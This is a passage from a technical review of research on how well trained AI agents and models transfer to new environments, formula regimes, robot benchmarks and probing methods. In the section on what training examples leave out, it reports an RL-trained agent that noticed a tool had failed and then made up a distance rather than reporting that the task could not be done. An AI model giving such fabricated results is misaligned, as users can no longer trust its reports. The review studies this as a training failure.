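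Training in WebShop, like training in BabyAI, caused a collapse. An agent trained in ALFWorld scored 72.9 in BabyAI, but after further training in WebShop it scored 49.7, well below the untrained model's 67.0. WebShop doesn't list the valid actions, which is another reason to doubt that such a list is needed to cause this kind of collapse.

A model trained in all five environments in turn performed about as well as one trained on a random mixture of them, though with somewhat more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. A developer who knows which environments an agent will work in can therefore train it in each one in turn without losing much performance. Environments that could not be included in training remain difficult.

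### Which training environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues studied this case in WebShop, ALFWorld and two added environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Llama 3.1 almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, and GRPO cannot learn from groups of attempts that all fail, so they prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had a supervised warm-up, learning to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the original model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

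Each starting model was trained in one environment at a time, and every experiment was repeated three times. Scores in the held-out environments mostly fell, and with the warmed-up model they fell in all 12 combinations. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, calculated from these results. A "state" here is the text the agent reads before each action.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in the training environment | Average change elsewhere |
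|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that two properties of a training environment protect an agent's performance in other environments. One is state information richness, the amount of information the agent must sift through, which they measure in characters. The other is planning complexity, which they measure by the length of an attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban are high or fairly high on both, while WebShop requires less planning and ALFWorld provides less information.

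Training in a more realistic environment did not improve transfer. SciWorld resembles a more difficult ALFWorld, since both involve handling objects in rooms, yet the model's success rate in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, and only to 13.0% after training on Sokoban's abstract grid.

Four environments are very few for identifying two causes, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative. Their measure of planning is also questionable because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so an environment can score highly just because the model usually fails there. Ranking the four environments by how often the warmed-up model failed gives the same order as ranking them by this measure.

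Another possible explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more, since the largest gain in the table, in ALFWorld, came with the largest loss elsewhere. Liu and colleagues checked this by doubling the training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there to 68.4 points, more than in ALFWorld. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points but stayed below ALFWorld's 6.7. So the choice of environment seems to affect forgetting apart from how much the model learns, although part of Sokoban's original advantage came from shorter training.

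### Adding irrelevant detail

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed the amount of information in the states but kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. In half of the training attempts, they inserted irrelevant text, such as a remark that the apple is red or the wall is blue. Success in held-out environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 percentage points. Performance in the training environment hardly changed. The largest gain was for agents trained in Sokoban and tested in WebShop, whose success rate rose from 15.0% to 24.8%.

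This supports their view that an agent transfers better if it has had to pick out what matters. Adding text also takes much less work than building a new environment. The extra text reduced the damage from training, but in 14 of the 15 cases the model still did worse in the new environment than it had before any training.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples adds a monitor to an ALFWorld room and displays a WebShop page on it. An agent trained on text like this would have seen some of WebShop, so WebShop would no longer be a fully unseen environment for it.

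### Why one study found small gains and the other found losses

Both studies used WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results for this pair are easy to compare. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' 7B model gained 5.7 points in WebShop, while Liu and colleagues' models lost 19.2 and 7.8. After training in WebShop, the 7B model lost 2.4 points in ALFWorld, and Liu and colleagues' models lost 15.0 and 4.9.

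The models and settings differ in many ways, but the starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues started with a general-purpose model with no special preparation for either environment. Liu and colleagues' models had just learned some of their WebShop skill, from 20 steps of reinforcement learning or from the warm-up, and could forget it when trained in ALFWorld. The drop in WebShop therefore partly measures forgetting, which is different from failing to transfer what the models learned in ALFWorld.

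The warm-up included WebShop and reduced forgetting there, but it increased forgetting in Sokoban, which was not included. Training in Sokoban lowered the warmed-up model's WebShop success only from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with a fall from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up. Training in WebShop lowered the warmed-up model's Sokoban success from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model stayed at about 12.5%. Since the warm-up examples from WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own attempts, including failures, mere familiarity with an environment seems to protect performance there, while performance suffers in environments that the warm-up leaves out.

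### Writing out reasoning before acting

Liu and colleagues normally had the model write out its reasoning before each action. When they turned this thinking mode off in both training and testing, success in the training environment sometimes rose. One model trained in ALFWorld reached 77% there without thinking and 73% with it. But most scores in held-out environments fell, some of them sharply. The warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with thinking and 1.0% without.

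Their interpretation is that a model acting without written reasoning can learn direct links between familiar situations and actions, which are enough in training but useless elsewhere, whereas a model that reasons can work out what the new situation requires. This is plausible and resembles the shortcuts in the Atari experiments. But the comparison doesn't show how the starting models do in each environment without thinking, which is an important control. Without it, some of the difference may come from having no chance to reason during the test, whatever happened in training. There were also exceptions. After training in WebShop, both models did better in Sokoban without thinking.

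### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

The alternative to reinforcement learning (RL) is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples of good behaviour. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. The claim in its title seems to conflict with the tiny held-out gains above and with the results of *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared many openly available models with their versions from before RL post-training and also trained models on single domains. Both parts of that study found large gains on tasks similar to the training data, but on tasks that called for different patterns of reasoning, the gains were inconsistent and could vanish.

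The difference between near transfer (to a variant of the training task) and far transfer (to a task with different tools, states or goals) explains most of the conflict between these results. Chu and colleagues tested near transfer by changing the rules or appearance of a card game and a navigation task. Liu and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is about near transfer. The strong results on hard WebShop tasks are also near transfer, while the 3-point gains in other environments are far transfer.

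The claims are also about different things, because reinforcement learning can transfer better than supervised training and still transfer poorly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. It also found, in controlled experiments with only mathematical training data, that models tuned with reinforcement learning transferred better than models tuned with supervision.

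Huan and colleagues attribute this advantage to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has produced itself. It did not matter whether the training signal came from rewards or supervision. If they are right, the more useful comparison is between models that learn from their own output and models that copy someone else's, rather than between reinforcement and supervised learning.

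### Small changes to an agent's tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning across changes ranging from a different keyword to a new subject. Their agents used 12 simulated tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. The tools could, for example, find a place's coordinates from its name or its telephone number from its coordinates. Names and numbers were random, so the agents had to use the tools. Before training, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 answered 29% of questions correctly. Supervised training raised this to 82% and reinforcement learning to 91%.

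The table shows how much of this accuracy each agent kept after a change. Where Lv and colleagues altered one tool at a time, the figures are averages over the tools they tried.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A different keyword in the command format | 99% | 101% |
| Irrelevant text around the question | 91% | 67% |
| A random name for a tool | 79% | 94% |
| A familiar tool name with a new function | 61% | 75% |
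| A tool that returns nothing | 67% | 68% |
| An error message that names a replacement tool | 70% | 98% |
| A new discount rate in a tool's description | 88% | 101% |
| A reversed order of tools | 48% | 48% |
| A medical version of the whole task | 72% | 96% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning usually held up better, especially when it had to read a tool's description or react to an error, but it did clearly worse when irrelevant text surrounded the question.

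The last two rows are the most interesting for transfer. The medical version replaces the questions, tools and answers, but the transfer is less far than it looks, because every old tool has an exact counterpart (a tool for finding a hospital's coordinates replaces the one for finding a place's coordinates) and the steps come in the same order. The agent trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all its accuracy on this version. The reversed version keeps the subject but changes the order of the steps. In training, an agent had to look up a place's coordinates before it could get the telephone number, whereas in the test a tool gave the number directly from the name, and the other look-ups were reversed too. The new descriptions explained all this, but both agents lost half their accuracy and often acted as if the old order still applied.

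How different a task looks is therefore a poor guide to whether behaviour will transfer to it. These agents had learned mostly a sequence of steps, which they could apply to new material but had trouble rearranging. For most of its training, the supervised agent did worse with the reversed tools (13% to 17% correct) than the untrained model (20%), a case of negative transfer, but it improved to 40% by the end.

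### What the training examples leave out

The supervised agent probably struggled with errors because every tool worked in its demonstrations, so it had never seen a reason to change its plan. In one test, a tool replied that a setting had changed from 2 to 3. The agent invented a meaning for the new number and carried on with an unrelated search. An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes its own mistakes during training and loses reward if it ignores the error messages. This fits Huan and colleagues' emphasis on learning from one's own behaviour.

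Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the supervised examples to include renamed tools, unexpected replies and breakdowns, but did not use the same variations as the tests. In the hardest version of the test with familiar names and new functions, the loss of accuracy fell from 50% to 4%. Much of the apparent weakness of supervised training therefore came from the examples used.

Neither kind of training taught the agents to say when a task was impossible. Lv and colleagues set some tasks in which an essential tool broke down and nothing could replace it, so the agent should have reported that it could not complete the task. The untrained model did this 12% of the time and the supervised agent almost never. The agent trained with reinforcement learning often recognised the breakdown but made up an answer. In one case it wrote that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance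 of 10,000 metres. Every task in its training had a solution, so stopping had never earned a reward.

An agent that had learned to cope with one kind of surprise was still mostly unprepared for the others. Supervised examples of unrecoverable breakdowns raised the rate of correct refusals to 99%. Alone, these examples helped little when familiar tool names had new functions, and the loss there was still 39%. Examples of unexpected but recoverable replies raised the rate of correct refusals to only 2%.

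## Tests that change one condition and keep the rest fixed

Moving an agent from ALFWorld to WebShop changes its commands, its goals and the text it reads, so a low score in WebShop could come from any of these differences. Changing one condition at a time avoids this ambiguity. Lv and colleagues, for example, reversed the order of their agents' tools but kept the subject the same, so they could attribute the lost accuracy to the order.

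### Formulas outside their range

Many formulas in physics hold only under certain conditions, which physicists also call regimes. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 72 cases, mostly from atmospheric science, in which a familiar formula stops working and another must replace it.

Carbon dioxide is one example. Adding it to the air traps extra heat, measured in watts per square metre. For a small rise above 280 parts per million (ppm), the extra heat is nearly proportional to the rise, but for larger rises it follows a logarithm. If *C* is the new concentration, the two formulas are

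- linear: 5.35 × (*C* − 280) / 280
- logarithmic: 5.35 × ln(*C* / 280)

At 285 ppm, the linear formula gives 0.096 and the correct logarithmic one gives 0.095, so either works. At 560 ppm, twice the starting level, they give 5.35 and 3.71, so a model that keeps using the linear formula overestimates the extra heat by 44%.

The table shows four of the other cases, each with the answers to one sample problem.

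| Quantity | When the standard formula fails | Standard formula's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltwater from snow | The snow is below 0 °C and has to warm up first | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| Falling speed of a tiny particle | The particle is about as small as the gaps between air molecules' collisions | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| Speed shown by a weather radar | The true speed is beyond the radar's range | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |
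| Width of a spectral line | The air pressure is very low | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |

Every case comes in four versions:

- inside, where the standard formula holds;
- outside, where one changed quantity makes it fail;
- formula given, which is the outside problem plus a sentence stating the correct formula;
- warning only, which is the outside problem plus a sentence warning that the standard method fails, without a replacement.

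Ran and colleagues kept a case only if its two formulas agreed within 2% inside the regime and differed by at least 15% outside it. They also included every quantity the correct formula needs in all the versions. The models answered by writing a short program, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value.

### What the four versions separate

The main test covered 16 configurations of openly available models, some with thinking mode on and some with it off. All scored 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the regime than inside it. With thinking off, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 28 points, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost between 12 and 32.

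The drop seems to come from the model using the old formula outside its regime, not simply from the new numbers being harder to work with. Depending on the configuration, 32% to 69% of the wrong answers outside the regime were within 2% of the old formula's value. In those cases, the model had usually applied the old formula and calculated correctly.

Stating the correct formula in the problem closed most of the gap, so the models could handle the arithmetic. The warning alone raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 points. It should have helped much more if the models' main problem had been overlooking the change.

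Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside each problem, whether the standard formula applied. It answered "no" for 32% of the outside problems and 6% of the inside ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. But it made little use of this ability, since the standard formula's value accounted for 53% of its wrong answers when it had called the formula invalid and 52% when it had called it valid.

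On 17 of the cases, the same model solved 23% of the outside problems unaided. It solved 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. Choosing among formulas is therefore a separate difficulty from recalling them. The experiment can't show whether a formula that a model fails to use is missing from the model or just hard to retrieve.

### Textbook problems and thinking mode

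Models might do worse on any problem that departs from a familiar one. To check this, Ran and colleagues made "traps" by changing one condition in ordinary textbook problems. The change invalidates the usual method in regime traps, but in geometry traps it alters a detail and leaves the method valid. Accuracy fell 12.7 points more on a set of 54 regime traps than on geometry traps (95% interval 4.4 to 21.3). This extra loss is smaller than most of the losses in the 72 matched cases, but it suggests that a change of regime lowers accuracy by more than unfamiliarity alone would.

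On a separate set of 46 regime traps, thinking mode raised the scores of two frontier models, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 57% to 97% and GPT-5.5 from 78% to 99%. At least among the strongest models, misuse of formulas is therefore mainly a weakness of those that answer without thinking. Ran and colleagues did not run these two models in thinking mode on the 72 matched cases.

Thinking was less reliable in weaker models. It raised the share of traps Qwen3-8B solved from 9% to 29%, but widened the gap between inside and outside problems from 31 to 53 points. The model probably gained more on problems where the standard formula works than on the exceptions.

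### What reinforcement learning repaired

Ran and colleagues then trained two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, without showing them the formulas. Training Qwen3-8B on 190 ordinary textbook problems raised its accuracy by 24 points on similar unseen problems and by 19 points on problems from hydrology, soil science, environmental chemistry and ecology. With random rewards, the changes were between −3.9 and +3.0 points, so the gains depended on rewarding correct answers.

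These averages don't show which formulas the model learned to replace. In a second experiment, the researchers divided 70 of the physical cases into two groups, trained the models on one and tested them on the other, then swapped the groups. Accuracy on the 46 regime traps rose from 2% to 17% for Qwen3-8B and from 35% to 55% for Qwen3.5-9B, which is about the same as the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking turned off. But Qwen3-8B gained only 2 to 9 points on the outside problems of physical cases it had not trained on.

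Even among the cases in the training set, success depended heavily on how often the model had solved the case before training. The training method is a relative of GRPO, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)^8 and all eight succeed with probability *p*^8. The chance of a mixed group, which is the only kind that teaches anything, is

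1 − (1 − *p*)^8 − *p*^8

This is about 4% when *p* is 0.005 and 57% when *p* is 0.1. The table compares it with what Qwen3-8B learned in the 65 cases where the model's accuracy outside the regime started below 50%. A case counts as learned if that accuracy reached 50%.

| Correct attempts before training | Chance of a mixed group | Cases learned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | Under 4% | 6 of 32 |
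| 0.5% to 2% | 4% to 15% | 10 of 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 15% to 57% | 7 of 9 |
| 10% or more | 57% or more | 10 of 10 |

The pattern was less regular for Qwen3.5-9B, which had only a few cases in the middle rows. When Ran and colleagues reran the programs behind the rare successes with new numbers, only about half still gave the right answer, so some of those successes were flukes.

Qwen3-8B trained for another 200 steps on eight cases it had failed to learn, sampling each problem about ten times as often as before, and still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of roughly 8,500 attempts earned a reward.

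### Worked examples

If reinforcement learning fails because the model almost never produces the right formula, a few worked examples should help it learn. Ran and colleagues chose 17 cases that Qwen3-8B rarely solved and had not learned through reinforcement learning. They randomly assigned each case zero, one, two or four worked examples before repeating the training, so that the cases with examples were not systematically easier than the rest. The model had written the examples itself in an earlier session, when the problem stated the formula.

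Examples raised final accuracy outside the regime by 61 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 39 to 83. Over two training runs, the model learned 16 of 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without. A single example brought accuracy to only 3%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%. This fits the calculation above, because an example only has to make success common enough for some groups of eight to contain both successes and failures.

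The form of the help mattered. Training the model on a sentence that stated the formula had no clear effect (a gain of 6.5 points, with an interval from −9 to 20), and the model rarely used the sentence's content in its solutions. A smaller replication with another model, Ministral 3 8B, gave an estimate in the same direction as the main experiment but was inconclusive (50 points, with an interval from −20 to 94).

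Another method trained Qwen3-8B to match, at each word of its own solutions, what a copy of itself would write next if given the formula. Accuracy on seven cases it had never solved rose from zero to 71%, but stayed at zero when the copy was given a formula from a different case.

### Right answers without better judgement

Ran and colleagues found that, on the cases two models had learned through reinforcement learning, the models gave more correct answers but became worse at judging which regime a problem was in. They measured this judgement by taking the share of problems outside the standard formula's valid regime in which the model called the formula invalid, and subtracting the same share for problems inside it. The difference fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

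The carbon dioxide formulas suggest how this could happen. The logarithmic formula is accurate for small rises as well as large ones, so a model that always uses it earns the full reward in both regimes without having to learn where the linear formula stops working. Ran and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish such a model from one that picks the right formula for each regime. Always using the logarithmic formula is an improvement for answering these problems, but it is less useful to a scientist who asks the model whether an existing calculation is valid.

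Training also raised the share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that matched the old formula's value, by 20 percentage points from 31% in cases outside the training set. But the model failed on a different set of cases after training, so this doesn't show that individual errors became harder to detect.

Judgement improved when it was part of the reward. Models that also earned something for correctly judging the regime did better at this on untrained cases than models rewarded only for answers, by 25 points for Qwen3-8B and 55 for Qwen3.5-9B. (Accuracy also differed between the two kinds of training by more than the study's preset limit, which makes the comparison less clean.)

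It is uncertain how far any of these repairs extend beyond the study's own problem templates, though a single example is discouraging. In one template, a cloud's buoyancy depends on the weight of the water it carries. Every model that trained on this template reached 100% on it, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook thunderstorm problem that needed the same correction.

### A demonstrated rule in a new situation

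An agent can also learn while in use, from instructions and examples in its context, without any change to its network. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, tested this with 160 tasks on computers and simulated robots. Each task has an arbitrary rule, such as which letter case to use when rewriting a notification. The agent learns the rule from a written description or a video demonstration, then acts at one of three levels:

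- replay, which repeats the demonstrated situation exactly;
- resample, which uses new items in the same environment;
- relocate, which moves the task to an environment with a different layout and style or, for robots, a different arm, table and friction.

Replay and resample can be compared directly on thirteen computer tasks. The table shows the success rates, with averages for the four weaker models.

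| Agent | Video, replay | Video, resample | Text, replay | Text, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 84.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Four weaker models | 84.6% | 46.2% | 57.7% | 53.9% |

On the replayed tasks, the weaker models did much better with a video than with a written rule. But nearly half of their success with videos disappeared when the items changed, so they had largely been copying the demonstrated actions. A test limited to the replayed tasks would have made them look good at learning by watching. Success with written rules did not drop as sharply, so the drop with videos wasn't simply due to the new items making the tasks harder.

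The two frontier agents also mostly kept their success in unfamiliar applications. On 37 tasks taught by video, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 78.4% of the resampled tasks and 81.1% of the relocated ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 75.7% and 73.0%. The largest drop for either agent was three tasks, for Opus 5.5 with written rules. The weaker models improved, probably because some of the replacement applications were easier to use.

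Each task has three versions of its rule, with the same goal and starting situation. An agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one of them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 49%, 49% and 76% of the computer tasks under the three versions, but on only 38% under all three. Without any rule, the agents tested succeeded on at most 8% of the tasks.

As with the physics formulas, knowing the rule did not ensure success. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about the computer rules, but it completed only 58% of the matching tasks. For the robot tasks, it answered 98% of the questions correctly and completed only 20% of the tasks. So a low score on a relocated robot task may reflect clumsy handling rather than a failure to transfer the rule.

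### Hidden rules in reshuffled games

Unlike ICLWorld, where the agent is taught the rule, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to discover the rules by playing. It has 20 new text games with odd hidden rules, including one where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay the same.

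For these ten games, Li and colleagues added a control in which the same agent plays the same instance every time. They measured how many points the score rose per episode over ten episodes, on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible score. All but one of the agents in the table ran in OpenCode, a program that gives a language model tools and records its work. The other ran in Codex, a similar program from OpenAI.

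| Agent | Points gained per episode, same instance | Points gained per episode, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 learned fastest in the control, where nothing changed, but more than half of that advantage came from details that were useless in the next instance. Opus 5 learned more slowly in the control but faster in the reshuffled games, so anyone choosing a model for a changing environment from the control alone would have picked the wrong one.

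In one game, the player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes. GPT-5 Mini, which was not part of the reshuffling comparison, used menu position as a shortcut in three of its episodes. It served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the menus changed and the king sometimes refused the dish. In another run, Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected dishes and worked out which features the king required. Those features stayed the same when the menus changed, and Opus 5 repeatedly scored 100 with new menus.

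The two rows for GPT-5.6-SOL suggest that transfer depends on more than the model. Reshuffling halved its rate of learning in OpenCode but made no noticeable difference in Codex, partly because it learned more slowly in Codex when nothing changed. Li and colleagues ran each game only three times per condition, so small differences in the table may be chance.

A slower rise in score does not show whether an agent failed to find the hidden rule or found it and failed to use it. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, separate these two failures by having one agent play the first few tasks and a second agent continue from the record of those tasks. They can then compare how well agents gather evidence by swapping only the first agent, and how well they use it by swapping only the second.

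### Robots at a rearranged table

Robot researchers have used one-condition tests heavily since 2025, mostly with LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. Vision-language-action models control the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible shifts in where objects start, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

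*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven conditions one at a time. The table shows success rates for two of the ten models it tested.

| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
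| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT appears to handle reworded instructions quite well, but this is because it ignores the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the robot still tended to go for the original object.

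A good score after a change can mean that the agent never used the thing that changed. Researchers can check for this by adding a second change that should alter the agent's behaviour, as Fei and colleagues did with the tomato sauce and as ICLWorld does with its three rules.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested robot models that had exceeded 90% success on the standard test. Told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, a robot reached for the bottle's usual place even after the experimenters had removed the bottle. It did nearly the same when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". Success rates collapsed when objects moved or the task changed.

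Later policies are much less fragile in some of these respects. *E0.5* (2026) reports success on 88.8% of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 altered tasks without training on them, and on about 84% of those with a moved camera or a different starting pose. Language also has more influence on later policies, though unevenly. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four newer policies and found that random sentences lowered the success of all of them, while replacing a noun usually had less effect. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that when its policy fails after a change of task, it still typically carries out the task it was trained on.

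Varied training data helps more with some conditions than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with moved cameras, but only from 22% to 30% with altered starting poses.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, to move a robot arm. The model succeeded on only 74% of the standard LIBERO tasks. But on new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 0.75% for π0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations. It also completed 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. The two systems differ in size, training and use of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped.

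### What matched runs add to an average

Averages can hide important differences in these results. The next table compares Tang and colleagues' model with π0.5 and the policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) on four of the changes in LIBERO-PRO. The third column is the mean for reworded instructions and restyled objects, calculated from the published figures.

| Policy | New task | Swapped positions | Reworded or restyled | Average of the four |
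|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HABILIS Brain 0* | 21.5% | 18.1% | 82% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 0.75% | 20.8% | 96% | 53.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | 57.4% | 57.5% | 67% | 62.1% |

The third policy is far better than the others when the robot has to do something different and clearly worse when it should do the same thing as before, which makes it slightly better on average.

Matching individual tasks reveals still more. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a new kind of robot policy and a baseline on the same altered tasks, once each. In one comparison, there were 71 moved-camera tasks that only the new policy completed and 9 that only the baseline completed. If the two were equally good, those 80 tasks would split about evenly, give or take four or five, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. In a second comparison, built on another underlying model, the split was 31 to 28.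 The averages there were nearly equal, but the two policies had different outcomes on 59 tasks. (Some of those differences would appear even if one policy attempted every task twice.)

A third matched run can split a loss into its causes. If somebody bumps the camera while a robot is reaching for a block, the robot has to work with an unfamiliar view and also has to adjust in the middle of a movement. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, ran each case three times: with no change, with the change present from the start of the instruction, and with the change arriving partway through. The runs were identical up to the start of that instruction. The total loss is then the sum of two parts:

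(third run − first run) = (second run − first run) + (third run − second run)

The total loss combines the effect of the changed world with the effect of when the change happens. Ten policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 percentage points in total. Changes to what the robot sees caused a loss 5.4 points smaller when they happened partway through a run, probably because the robot had already made progress. This benefit disappeared when Pakdamansavoji moved the arm back to where it had started. Timing made no detectable difference for changes to the scene itself or to the robot. Comparing only two runs would not have separated the effect of the change from the effect of its timing.

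Pakdamansavoji also repeated 293 runs with no change, and 290 of them had the same outcome on every instruction. This check is useful because a matched pair is informative only if the two runs would have agreed without the change.

As in the Atari variants, the effects of single changes don't predict what happens when several occur together. Fei and colleagues tested this by multiplying proportions, which avoids the problem that scores can't fall below zero. If two changes act independently, and one leaves 80% of a robot's successes while the other leaves 70%, both together should leave 56%. For pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT's tasks, the robot generally kept a smaller share of its successes than this calculation predicts.

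### The experimenter chooses the change

A test that changes one condition can show clearly whether behaviour transfers across that change, but not whether it transfers across others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) lists 22 ways to alter a set of tasks before they begin, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate ranges from 0% to 93% depending on which one the experimenter picks. An experimenter could therefore use a fair test to show either that the model transfers well or that it transfers badly.

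Test designers also choose how large each change is. LIBERO-Plus shifts the camera by 15 to 75 degrees in some tests and only repaints the table in others, so its results don't establish that camera changes matter more than table changes in general. *RoboSeed* (2026) makes this point about its own scores. The name of a condition can also be ambiguous. *RageVLA* (2026) found two different position tests in LIBERO-PRO's published files, and only one counts towards the public ranking.

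Ran and colleagues chose cases in which the old and new formulas give clearly different answers, which makes misuse easy to detect. The loss of 13 to 57 points therefore does not estimate how often models misuse formulas in everyday scientific work, where many problems stay well inside the regime where the formula holds.

Test results are most misleading when a policy passes many tests that all leave out the same kind of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded on about 86% of the tasks in LIBERO-Plus, which covers seven kinds of change and thousands of variations. None of the seven gives the robot a new goal. When LIBERO-PRO gave it one, π0.5 failed more than 99% of the time.

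## Probes of internal representations and what they reveal about transfer

A linear probe on a network's activations can help to show why a robot policy like π0.5 ignores a new goal, which the robot's behaviour alone doesn't reveal. The network may not represent the instruction, in which case it needs better training on language. Or it may represent the instruction but still move the arm as usual, in which case it needs training that connects the instruction to the movements.

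### How to train a linear probe

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to test whether an agent plans ahead in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game. Its puzzles had four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid.

1. Choose a quantity. For each square, Bush and colleagues asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.
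2. Run the trained agent and record its activations, which are 32 numbers per square in each layer. The correct answers become known only when the episode is over, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do.
3. Fit the probe. It has a list of 32 weights, *w*, for each of the five answers. It multiplies each weight by the matching activation, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. Training adjusts these 160 weights and leaves the agent's network alone.
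4. Test the probe on new episodes. Bush and colleagues used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing.

A second set of probes predicted the agent's own steps. On most boards, the decoded arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plan grew more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve it.

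### Checking that the result is about the network

A probe is itself trained, so it may have learned to compute the answer rather than read it from the network's activations. One check is to train the same probe on the activations of an untrained network. Random weights still preserve some information about the input, so only the improvement over this baseline can be due to the network's training. Another check is to train the probe on the raw input. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the Sokoban board, and these did far worse than probes trained on activations.

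A third check is to shuffle the labels, pairing each recorded activation with a random answer, and train the probe again. A probe with more weights than examples can fit even random answers perfectly, but its score on new examples should fall to chance. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the test.

None of these checks shows that the policy uses the quantity. Suppose that an agent turns left or right depending on the sign of *u*·*g*, where *g* is its list of activations and *u* a list of weights inside the network, while a probe reads the speed of an oncoming car from *w*·*g*. If *u* and *w* are at right angles, *u*·*w* is zero, and for any number *c*

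*u*·(*g* + *cw*) = *u*·*g* + *c*(*u*·*w*) = *u*·*g*

Adding *cw* to the activations therefore changes the probe's speed reading but not the agent's turn. The probe would be accurate even though the agent would not use what the probe measures.

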